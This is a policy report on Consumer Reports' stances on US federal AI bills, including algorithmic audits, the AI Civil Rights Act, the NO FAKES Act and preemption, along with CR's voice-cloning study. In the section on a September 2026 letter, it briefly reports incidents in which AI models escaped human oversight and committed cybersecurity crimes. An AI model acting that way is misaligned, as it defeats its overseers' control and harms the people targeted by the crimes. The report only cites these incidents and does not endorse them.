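# Consumer Reports' positions on federal AI bills in Congress

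## What Consumer Reports is and how it takes positions on bills

Consumer Reports (CR) is an American nonprofit that tests and rates consumer products and lobbies for consumer protection laws. It began in 1936 as Consumers Union. It takes no outside advertising, and its shoppers buy the products it tests anonymously at retail prices. More than 130 scientists and engineers work in its 63 labs, according to CR's *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*. Its mission page, *What We Do*, lists more than 5 million members, though CR was still reporting six million in May 2025.

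CR has long combined product testing with lobbying. In 2000, after years of tests in which sport utility vehicles tipped over in sharp turns, it asked Congress for a rollover test for all cars. Such a test later became part of the federal safety ratings. CR's positions on artificial intelligence (AI) come from the same advocacy operation and cover bills that would make companies test the software they use to judge people, bills on cloned voices and deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI), and general privacy bills with rules on algorithms.

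Three members of the policy staff speak or write for CR on these subjects. Justin Brookman, director of technology policy, told senators in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), his testimony on deepfakes, that he had led that work for seven years. According to *Justin Brookman*, a Metaverse Safety Week speaker biography, he came to CR from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where he was policy director of the technology research office. The FTC is the US consumer protection agency that would enforce most of the bills in question. Grace Gedye, CR's policy analyst for AI, sat on a Colorado task force in 2025 on revising that state's AI law. Matt Schwartz works on privacy. He and Brookman wrote CR's 2023 comments on California's planned rules for automated decisions.

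### The path of a bill

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. For example, a House bill on labels for AI-generated images and sound went to two committees on April 23, 2026, the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker Congress Docket lists no later action (*Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, 2026).

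A committee that takes up a bill usually holds a hearing with invited witnesses and later a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber for a vote. To become law, the bill must pass both chambers with the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The SECURE Data Act, a House privacy bill, reached a subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, about six weeks after its introduction, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*.

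A bill must pass within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsor must reintroduce it to try again. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September. The same week, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way to pass a law. By early December less than a month remained, so most of these bills will probably have to be reintroduced. Sponsors often rewrite a bill before reintroducing it, and CR's support for one version does not automatically extend to the next.

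### What a position commits CR to

Gedye and Scherer's slides on the New Mexico legislature's website, *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, describe the work of CR's advocates as "testifying, writing letters of support, mobilizing members, coordinating civil society". (Matt Scherer works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit.) These activities produce different kinds of documents, some of which contain far more of CR's own thinking than others.

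The least detailed way CR takes a position is through a listed endorsement. A member of Congress who introduces a bill often issues a press release naming the organizations that support it. The list shows that CR backs the bill but not why, and the sponsor's office writes the rest of the release. In his 2025 testimony, Brookman told senators that CR had supported both federal and state legislation on automated decisions. His only citation for the federal legislation was Senator Ed Markey's press release on the AI Civil Rights Act. For the state legislation, he cited CR's own release on the Colorado law, which supported signing it but called for strengthening it. Unlike Markey's release, CR's explains what it thought was wrong with the text.

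A joint letter presents an argument shared by its signatories. In December 2024, CR signed a letter about Colorado's AI law with twelve other signatories, including unions and disability and privacy groups (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). CR supports what such a letter asks for, but an outsider cannot tell which signatory wanted which sentence, or what CR would have added had it written alone.

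CR writes its own press statements and publishes them quickly. It released its statement on the SECURE Data Act the day the bill was introduced, quoting Brookman's verdict. Such statements are good evidence of whether CR supports or opposes a bill and of its main reason, but they rarely go through the bill clause by clause.

CR's letters and testimony give more detail about its positions. A letter to a committee under CR's name alone usually concerns a particular bill and can include the changes CR wants. Conditional support, meaning support for a bill's aim together with requests for specific amendments, tends to appear here. In March 2026, for example, CR told a Hawaii Senate committee that it supported a bill against surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to set individual prices) "with suggested amendments", according to Consumer Reports' *Our Work*. CR's comments to federal agencies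 can be even more detailed. Consumer Reports' *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), a letter to the Treasury Department, answers five of the department's questions with footnoted discussion of how lenders can explain a model's output.

Testimony goes into a hearing's official record under the names of the witness and CR, and committee members can question the witness about it. It is often the fullest account of CR's reasoning. But many hearings cover a subject rather than a specific bill, so a long statement may contain only a paragraph on any one proposal. Praise there for a bill's purpose is a weaker commitment than a letter urging a committee to pass the bill.

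### The 2024 recommendations

Consumer Reports (CR) published its general recommendations on AI policy on March 5, 2024, according to its own listing. The short version is *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, and the full guide is *Consumer Protection Policies for the AI Era*, by Gedye and Brookman. CR wrote the recommendations for Congress, state legislatures and regulators, and they are the closest thing it has to a standard for assessing a bill.

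Much of the list concerns automated decision systems, software that makes decisions about people or helps humans make them. CR wants rules for using these systems in consequential decisions, those that affect important parts of a person's life, such as a job, a home, a loan or medical care. CR's examples also include promotions, insurance rates and utility bills. A company would have to disclose that it is using such a system. If the decision went against a consumer, the company would have to explain why, clearly enough for the person to tell whether the decision was based on wrong information, and suggest steps the person could take to get a better result next time.

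CR asks for two kinds of testing. The first is an impact assessment, in which the company tests its own system for error, bias and other harm, documents the results, and fixes the problems it finds. The second is an independent audit, in which someone outside the company tests the system before release and regularly afterward, with regulators overseeing the auditors. A bill can require one without the other. CR was already asking for independent evaluation before release in 2022, when it welcomed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles, and urged Congress to write the blueprint's recommendations into law.

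The privacy proposals are based on data minimization, which means a company should collect, use, keep and share only the data it reasonably needs to provide what the consumer asked for, with limited exceptions. CR also wants to bar companies from selling or sharing personal data that generative AI tools collect, and to ban most remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in places open to the public. For enforcement, it wants more money for the FTC and state regulators, protection for whistleblowers, and a private right of action, which would let people harmed by a faulty or biased algorithm sue the company themselves.

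CR's most demanding item is a rule about complexity, under which a company should not use a tool for consequential decisions if it cannot give specific, accurate and usable explanations of the tool's output. In the Treasury letter, CR applied this rule to lenders. Some techniques explain an opaque model by examining it from outside. SHAP leaves out input variables over many rounds and measures how the results change, while LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. CR accepted that such approximations may be adequate for marketing or fraud monitoring, but doubted that they were adequate for explaining loan refusals, because they can miss variables that the model has inferred and the ways variables interact. CR saw a strong argument for making loan decisions with models that people can understand from the start.

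That choice may make predictions less accurate, as CR acknowledged, because an interpretable model cannot be as complex. CR also listed wider access to credit for people with short credit histories among the benefits of machine learning. A lender could reply that a ban on its most accurate model would lead it to reject some of the applicants CR wants to help. How often that would happen is an empirical question that CR's letter does not settle. The law already requires creditors to tell rejected applicants the key factors behind the refusal, but a duty to give reasons would be new for most hiring decisions.

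In May 2024, Consumer Reports also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,022 American adults and found that majorities were uncomfortable with the use of algorithms in loan decisions, tenant screening, medical diagnosis and the analysis of video job interviews. This discomfort is some reason for Congress to act, but Congress can infer little from it about whether people would prefer audits, explanations or bans.

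CR has mostly restated its recommendations since then. In September 2024, it gave New York legislators much the same list in *CR submits testimony AI and consumer protection to New York Assembly*. In *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025), CR softened one demand by accepting well-funded enforcement by state offices as an alternative to a private right of action.

Two bills can contain every item on the list and still differ greatly in effect, depending on their definitions. Gedye and Scherer warned legislators about New York City's rules on hiring software, which took effect in 2023. The rules covered only systems that effectively replace human judgment or dominate the decision, so an employer could conclude that its tool was one factor among many and publish nothing. Researchers who studied the law found almost no sign of compliance. It is unclear from this how many employers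 broke the law, because those whose tools fell outside the definition didn't have to publish anything. Either way, the city learned little about the software in use. Gedye and Scherer also advised against exemptions for trade secrets and for systems with a "human in the loop", which companies can easily claim and outsiders can hardly check.

### Existing law and the FTC

Consumer Reports (CR) holds that existing laws already guard against many of AI's harms. Its 2024 recommendations list civil rights statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, state privacy and consumer protection laws, and Section 5 of the FTC Act. CR's *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* puts the point more strongly, stating that existing consumer protection laws "apply to AI in full".

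Section 5, the broadest of these laws, bans unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy. A false claim about what an AI product can do is a simple case of deception. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC can use this test against a company whose product other people misuse. Brookman cited the FTC's successful suit against Qchex, an online service that let customers create checks on any bank account number without reasonable steps to confirm that the account was theirs. He argued that the same reasoning covers AI tools that mostly serve fraud, but conceded that a general chatbot is a harder case because its maker cannot easily foresee every abuse and restrictions may block good uses.

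The FTC lacks staff and strong remedies. Brookman put its workforce at 1,221 in May 2025, down from 1,746 in 1979, and those employees handle both consumer protection and competition cases. The agency cannot obtain civil penalties for most violations of Section 5. It used to recover consumers' losses through the courts, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed that power in many cases, and Congress has not restored it. A new statute can make civil penalties available by requiring the FTC to treat a violation as a breach of one of its own trade rules, which courts can penalize.

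CR wants Congress to give the FTC more money and restore its old refund power. An opponent of new AI laws could accept the case so far and answer that those two steps are enough. CR's argument for going further depends on secrecy. Section 5 does not generally require companies to test a system before release or tell people that it exists, and a rejected job applicant who never learns that software scored the application cannot complain about it. The older statutes are also limited in scope. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people correct errors in their credit reports, but, as CR noted in *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*, it does not cover many other situations in which a business may rely on wrong data. These gaps are a good argument for disclosure and a right of correction, but the case for mandatory outside audits also needs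 evidence that they find faults companies' own tests miss.

### Preemption

Many AI and privacy bills also contain a clause on preemption, a federal law's override of state laws on the same subject. States may add stricter rules if Congress sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. Congress can also choose whether to override only the state rules that conflict with the federal law or every state rule on the subject.

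The argument for a ceiling is that fifty sets of rules hurt both companies and consumers. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in its testimony *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) that state privacy laws impose inconsistent duties on businesses and protect people unevenly. CR made a similar observation in *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a white paper on AI in finance. It credited Colorado, California and New York with starting to fill gaps in the law but called the result "regulatory fragmentation rather than coherent protection".

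Consumer groups mostly answer that a uniform federal standard is worth having only if it is strong enough. A federal bill that bars stronger state rules can improve the law in a state that has none of its own but weaken it in California. In June, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it". State regulators have their own laws to defend, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces that state's privacy law, opposed the SECURE Data Act over its preemption language (*H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act*, 2026). CR also takes this side. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and it welcomed the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

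## Support for required testing: the Algorithmic Accountability Act and rules for advanced AI

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large companies test the software they use for important decisions about people and report on the tests to the FTC. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the current Senate version, S. 2164, in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 5511, that September. The bill would not override state or local laws, so CR's objection to weak federal laws that block stronger state ones does not apply. Its prospects in this Congress are poor. All 31 House sponsors are Democrats, and LegiScan's *US HB5511* and *US SB2164* showed no action on either version beyond referral to committee by late August 2026.

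### What the bill would require

Whether a company must comply depends mainly on its size. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, a bill tracker's summary of the House version, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough: more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million consumers, households or devices. Software makers with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity must also comply if they build systems for those larger companies. A landlord with a few buildings would be exempt, but a mid-sized firm that builds tenant-screening software for large landlords would have to test it.

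The bill calls consequential decisions "critical decisions", and the House version covers those about jobs, housing, education, health care, credit, utilities, family planning and legal services. Under the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a decision counts if it significantly affects a person's access to such a service or its cost or terms. Software that sets rents or interest rates would therefore need testing, but software that sets grocery prices would need it only if the FTC added that category.

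The impact assessment has thirteen parts. A bank replacing its loan officers' judgment with a scoring model, for example, would first describe the old process, its known harms and the reasons for changing it. It would consult employees and outsiders, such as advocates for the people affected, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It would measure the model's performance in tests and in use, and compare the results by race, sex, age, disability, religion, socioeconomic status and other traits where it had the data. It would also document where its data came from, how it protected privacy, and whether applicants could opt out, appeal or learn which factors would have changed the outcome. Finally, it would list the likely harms, what it did about each, and why it left any in place.

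These duties apply only "to the extent possible", and a company that cannot carry one out must explain why. The bill mentions independent auditing only as one way of consulting outsiders, along with methods such as asking for feedback, while CR's 2024 recommendations would make independent audits compulsory. The bill also requires companies to assess whether they offer consumers an explanation or an appeal, but it gives consumers no right to either.

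The company would keep the full assessment. The FTC would receive a summary before the system goes into use and another every year, including performance results and any differences between groups. The public would see much less, through a searchable FTC database listing the company, the decision, the data sources where possible, the kinds of performance measures used and any web page for appeals. The database would not have to include the results of bias tests, so a rejected borrower might not be able to learn whether the bank's system performed worse for people of the borrower's race.

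The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. The bill would give the agency a Bureau of Technology with at least 50 employees and add 25 enforcement staff. Those 75 positions would add about 6 percent to the FTC's May 2025 workforce. The FTC could seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill would not give individuals the right to sue.

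### Earlier versions and CR's endorsements

Wyden, Clarke and Senator Cory Booker introduced the first version in April 2019. The announcement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), said companies would have to "correct any issues they discover". It named three supporters as examples, but not CR.

The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022, adding the public database and, as Hendrix (2022) reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, the Bureau of Technology. CR endorsed this version. In the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), CR policy analyst Nandita Sampath called it "an important foundation" that would help researchers and policymakers identify whom these technologies affect and how. Sampath added that CR wanted to keep working with the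 sponsors on the most effective ways to reduce harm.

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2023 and stressed that it covered companies' use of generative AI for critical decisions. CR endorsed it again in *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), using the same wording under Brookman's name. CR's stated reason in both years was that the bill would produce information. CR also wanted to keep looking for effective remedies, which suggests that it saw the bill as a first step.

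The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025) did not list CR among the six organizations endorsing the 2025 House bill. This is weak evidence that CR changed its position, because the 2023 list was much longer and other groups on it, such as Access Now and the Center for Democracy & Technology, were also missing in 2025. In its 2025 paper on AI decision systems, CR still supported federal legislation to require testing. It is reasonable to think that CR still favors the bill's aim, but its documented endorsements are for the 2022 and 2023 texts.

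### CR's case for testing

In the 2025 paper *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, Consumer Reports built its case on examples of software that failed after companies started using it. One résumé screener treated playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance. A hiring test gave high marks for English to someone who answered only in German. Many hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it was biased against Black patients because it predicted who would spend the most on care rather than who would become sickest. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

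CR chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common such failures are. They do help show whether outside tests find faults that companies miss. Independent researchers discovered the problems with both hospital tools, and a reporter exposed the problems with the English test. A company that checked only how well the care algorithm predicted spending could have found nothing wrong. This supports CR's demand for independent audits more than it supports the self-assessment in the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

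The paper's requests largely follow CR's 2024 recommendations. They also include tests for compliance with existing law and a chance for people to correct errors and appeal. CR cited Colorado's 2024 law as an example. As passed, the law required companies to tell people about the software, explain a decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

CR had already criticized the impact-assessment model at the state level. In written testimony on a Massachusetts bill that would have required assessments from companies making more than $50 million a year, it supported the bill's goals but recommended stronger measures to reduce harm and wider coverage of worrying algorithms. The bill was probably H.4029 of 2021, which has a matching title. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.4029* would have required companies to consult outsiders only "if reasonably possible" and to "reasonably address"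 what they found, and it would have let them keep their assessments secret. It died in 2022.

S. 2164 partly addresses the complaint about coverage, because it includes smaller software makers that supply large companies. It does less to address harm, because a company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" serious negative effects but may leave some in place if it documents a compelling, nondiscriminatory reason. Other laws, including civil rights laws, would still apply to systems with those remaining effects.

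### Evidence from New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has been a practical test of mandatory audits since July 2023. An employer that uses certain software for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. CR helped study the results for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), in which 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. CR then emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

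The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers drew the sample mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer well-known internships, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The sample also included employers from a pilot search for posted audits, which may have raised the share of employers with audits.

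The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the law's narrow definition. Of the 26 employers that answered CR's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

The posted audits looked surprisingly good. They reported impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Federal regulators use a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below that line. This could be because the software was fair or because employers posted only favorable audits. An employer that publishes a bad result risks a discrimination suit that could cost far more than the city's fines.

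A later audit by the New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

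In *New Research*, a February 2024 Consumer Reports post about the study, Gedye reported that the researchers proposed that such laws cover software according to its function and that companies file their audits in a central database. S. 2164 comes close to both proposals. It covers software whose output serves as "a basis" for a decision, so an employer could not avoid its requirements by calling the tool one factor among several. Companies would also file summaries with the FTC, so the agency would know whose software to examine without waiting for complaints.

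Under the bill, unlike the city law, companies would give bias results to the FTC without having to publish them. This lowers the legal risk of an honest test but leaves journalists and job applicants unable to check it. Oversight would then depend on the FTC's ability to spot a bad assessment. The city agency missed most of the apparent problems in 32 audits, and the FTC would receive summaries every year from large companies across the economy. Seventy-five new employees may be too few to review them, and a future Congress could decline to fund those positions.

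Another objection is cost. A thirteen-part assessment for every covered system is a heavier burden than New York's audit, especially for a company just above the threshold. The New York study did not measure what audits cost, but one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for city jobs, though it used it elsewhere. That was a loss only if the software was better than the people who replaced it. Companies can reduce the expense by sharing audits. The 18 posted audits included only 13 distinct reports because some employers published the same report as their software supplier.

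Technology companies also object to disclosure itself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a New York law that requires a label beside some algorithmically set prices. It warned that such laws could discourage investment in pricing tools and make shoppers distrust harmless personalization. This argument is weaker against the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would put information in a database rather than beside a price.

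### The AI Civil Rights Act

The AI Civil Rights Act, which Democrats in both chambers reintroduced in December 2025, would require more of companies. It would ban the development and use of AI tools that discriminate and require independent audits, according to a statement by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which supports the bill. The group's explainer, *AI Civil Rights Act*, argues that companies' "internal checks aren't enough" and that people harmed by a system should be able to take legal action. The bill also includes a right to human review, according to *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from the Office of Senator Edward Markey.

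The AI Civil Rights Act is closer to CR's 2024 recommendations than the Algorithmic Accountability Act is, because it combines a ban on discrimination with outside testing and a way for individuals to seek redress. However, the only evidence that CR supports it is the citation in Brookman's May 2025 testimony, which came before the bill was reintroduced. The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) lists many endorsers, but CR is not among them.

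An employer could object that strict liability risks would push it back to using human judgment, which may be just as biased. Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so a job seeker who opts out of the software cannot know whether the alternative is fairer. The Algorithmic Accountability Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to examine the process that its software replaces. That comparison would also be useful under the stricter bill, because without it, a ban could remove an imperfect tool that was fairer than the managers who used it.

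### The September 2026 letter on advanced AI

Some of CR's 2024 recommendations go beyond decisions about individuals. CR wanted whistleblower protections and clearer liability for developers and deployers that fail to take precautions against misuse and unintended harm. These general positions do not commit CR to the text of any bill on whistleblowers or liability.

On September 16, 2026, CR joined 19 other organizations and five individuals in a letter to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology; and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which published the letter. The letter cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes, and it described the risks of the most advanced systems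 as catastrophic and "plausibly existential".

The letter's signatories mainly asked for binding safety standards for advanced AI set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory audits of both the models and their development by independent evaluators, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The letter names no bill, so CR's signature does not count as an endorsement of any proposal then before the Senate. Nor does it count as an endorsement of any bill on whistleblower protections or safety rules for children's chatbots, which the letter mentions only as further measures that deserve attention.

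The letter goes well beyond the subject of CR's 2025 paper. A résumé screener can treat applicants unfairly even if it is a simple statistical formula. The letter is about powerful general models, which can be dangerous before release and even if they never make decisions about consumers. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would not require a developer to test such a model for its ability to break into computers. CR demands independent testing of both kinds of system, but the tests would have to be very different.

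Supporters of voluntary rules can argue that companies can adopt new safeguards in weeks, whereas the rules under the Algorithmic Accountability Act would take about four years to take effect. Tests for advanced models also go out of date quickly, and a fixed standard could force developers to run useless ones. The cost would fall hardest on small developers. The signatories acknowledged that companies had made progress through voluntary agreements, but objected that these cover only what the companies allow. The argument about speed is strong against a statute that lists particular tests, but weaker against a law that lets an agency set and revise standards, which is closer to what the letter proposed.

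Critics of mandatory audits have a better argument in New York's experience. New York required independent hiring audits, yet the Comptroller's staff found many apparent problems, and Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination. In 2024 CR had called for consistent testing standards and for regulators to oversee the auditors. The letter includes neither safeguard, so Congress would have to add them.

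## Support with changes: the NO FAKES Act and voice cloning

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right to control realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. CR told senators in May 2025 that the bill could work if Congress amended it. A year later the sponsors introduced a new version that addresses several of CR's objections but still requires little of companies that sell voice-cloning software.

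### What the bill would do

NO FAKES stands for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. The bill's sponsors circulated a draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, by the law firm Manatt. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, lead the current Senate version, S. 4591. The House version is H.R. 8915, and both date from May 20, 2026.

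The right covers "digital replicas", which the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines as highly realistic computer-generated representations readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or likeness. An ordinary person would have the same right as a film star. The owner could license the right but not sell it outright. Heirs would hold it for ten years after the owner's death, or up to 70 if they kept using the voice or likeness publicly.

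Someone who knowingly published a replica without permission would owe the injured person at least $5,000 per work, and most companies would owe at least $25,000. The bill makes exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but not if the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

Many disputes would start with a notice to the website hosting the replica, which would have to remove it as soon as practical. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies of the same file, identified by digital fingerprints (codes that identify a specific file). A platform that follows these steps would get a safe harbor (protection from liability), while one that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. A separate safe harbor would cover software that can make replicas, unless its main purpose is to copy specific people without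 permission or it is marketed for that use.

### CR's objections in May 2025

Brookman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 21, 2025. Its chair, Blackburn, and its senior Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, both sponsored the NO FAKES Act. Brookman discussed the bill in one paragraph of a long statement. He welcomed the new rights for individuals and the stronger incentives for platforms to remove fakes, and said the bill "could be an effective solution with additional targeted amendments".

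Two of his objections were about wrongful removals. The 2025 bill had no counter-notice procedure, which would let the person who posted something contest its removal. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that governs removal requests over copyright, includes one. Without this procedure, a politician could claim that a genuine but embarrassing recording was a deepfake, and the person who posted it would have no formal way to get it restored. Platforms would also have little reason to investigate, because they would risk damages for leaving a file up and nothing for taking it down.

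Brookman also objected that the penalty for a dishonest removal request was as low as $5,000, which wealthy people could easily afford. That figure may come from the earlier version of the bill. The minimum in the April 2025 bill is $25,000, according to the bill tracker PRIA, and parts of the testimony seem to date from late 2024, since they describe a September 2024 FTC enforcement sweep as happening in "September of this year".

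He objected that the toolmakers' safe harbor exempted developers in all but the narrowest circumstances, while the bill overrode many state laws. A victim might then have no federal or state claim against the company whose software made the fake.

Finally, CR wanted the bill to better protect people from being tricked or pressured into signing away the right to make replicas of them. A new actor may have to accept whatever contract a studio offers, and few people read the terms of an app. Once someone has signed, the replica is authorized and the bill offers no remedy. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, developed this objection in The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), pointing out that an "authorized representative" could license a person's replica without the person's knowledge. This was a realistic danger because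 many young athletes, singers and models have already signed sweeping management contracts.

### The voice-cloning study

Most of CR's evidence to the subcommittee came from a study it had published that March. Voice-cloning software takes a short recording of someone speaking and produces an artificial copy of the voice. CR chose six free or cheap products with varying safeguards: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a CR employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio.

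Consumer Reports easily made a clone with ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. These four had no technical check of the speaker's consent. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a specific phrase first, which is harder to fake with a recording taken from social media. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a customer's name, email address or both.

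CR recommended that companies confirm consent, for example by having the speaker read a unique script, and collect credit card details so that investigators could trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. It also wanted companies to watermark their audio, offer a tool that detects it, block clones of celebrities and politicians, and refuse text containing phrases common in scams. CR suggested that companies consider supervising cloning themselves instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product.

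Six products are too few to show how common weak safeguards are, especially since CR picked them to represent a range of practices. The test showed that a stranger could make a clone, but it didn't measure how often the clone would fool a relative or how many criminals use these products. The results also reflect the products as they were in early 2025, and a company can add a consent check at any time.

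CR also collected stories from consumers about calls that imitated someone they knew. One man who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work fell for a caller who sounded like his nephew. Another member's grandfather was ready to send money until he reasoned that the family would have called him about a real emergency. These accounts show how the scam works, but they come from people who chose to write in and could not know whether the caller used AI. Criminals ran the same scam with human impersonators before cloning software existed. The evidence of misuse is firmer in politics. In 2024, a consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire residents not to vote in the primary.

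### The case for duties on toolmakers

Consumer Reports announced the study in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, arguing that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. The main precedent it offered senators was the FTC's case against Qchex, an online check service. Like Qchex, a voice-cloning company that relies on a ticked box lets customers use something that belongs to someone else without checking that they have permission. Brookman also cited nearly a hundred FTC cases since 2005 against companies that failed to protect personal data from foreseeable attacks.

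Section 5 balances harm against benefit, so it requires only cost-effective precautions. Brookman explained that this duty grows as misuse becomes more likely and more serious. Two of the six products in the study already required a spoken phrase, which suggests that a company can afford this precaution and still sell voice cloning.

CR's argument is weaker on the value of the products than on the missing safeguard. Early in the testimony, Brookman said voice cloning had many legitimate uses, including audio editing, film dubbing and narration. Later he said there were "limited positive use cases" for the tools and questioned whether companies should sell them at all. A company defending itself under Section 5 would quote the first statement. CR does not need the second statement, because a consent check would leave nearly all the legitimate uses available.

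Brookman considered general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT a harder case, but he still wanted their developers to prevent obvious abuses, and noted that ChatGPT had written ten fake restaurant reviews on request. These systems differ from specialist tools in degree, and some products fall in between. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, lists unauthorized voice generation among the model's risks. A rule that applied only to specialist voice products would not cover GPT-4o, so it would be better to require the consent check wherever a company offers voice cloning.

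A determined criminal could avoid these rules by using open-source software, which anyone can run without a company's checks. Brookman conceded this point about labels on AI-generated content, and it also applies to consent checks. Consent checks would mainly stop people who want a quick and easy tool, which probably includes many scammers but not the most skilled.

### What the 2026 version changed

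The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and reported it to the full Senate on June 24, 2026, and that version is the current text.

The NO FAKES Act lets people contest a removal with a counter-notice, but sending one is much harder than sending the original complaint. The complainant can sign electronically. The person who posted the material must sign on paper in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and agree to accept a lawsuit in federal court. The platform then passes the counter-notice, including the poster's address and telephone number, to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal these details to the person they depicted.

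A platform does not have to restore material even after a valid counter-notice. If it chooses to, it must wait at least 14 days, and it must take the material down again if the complainant sues. A parody posted in the last two weeks of an election campaign could therefore stay offline until after the vote. Manatt describes the procedure as modeled on the DMCA, but the DMCA accepts an electronic signature. CR asked for a counter-notice and got one, though many people with a good case would probably not use it.

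The minimum penalty for a dishonest removal request is now clearly $25,000, or the victim's losses and legal costs if those are greater. The bill also makes careless requests riskier by treating a failure to consider in good faith whether an exception applies as a knowing misrepresentation. But the same minimum applies to a dishonest counter-notice, and it is five times what an individual would owe for posting one unauthorized replica. The penalty may deter an ordinary user who is unsure whether a video counts as parody more than it deters a celebrity with a legal team.

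The committee did more about consent. The version introduced in May still let an authorized representative sign for a living adult, which Rothman had complained about. The committee's text requires the adult's own signature. It also prevents creditors from taking the right through bankruptcy or a court order. Licenses can last at most ten years and must describe the intended uses in a "reasonably specific" way, though courts would have to decide what that means. A representative can still sign for a child, but a court must approve the license, which ends when the child turns 18.

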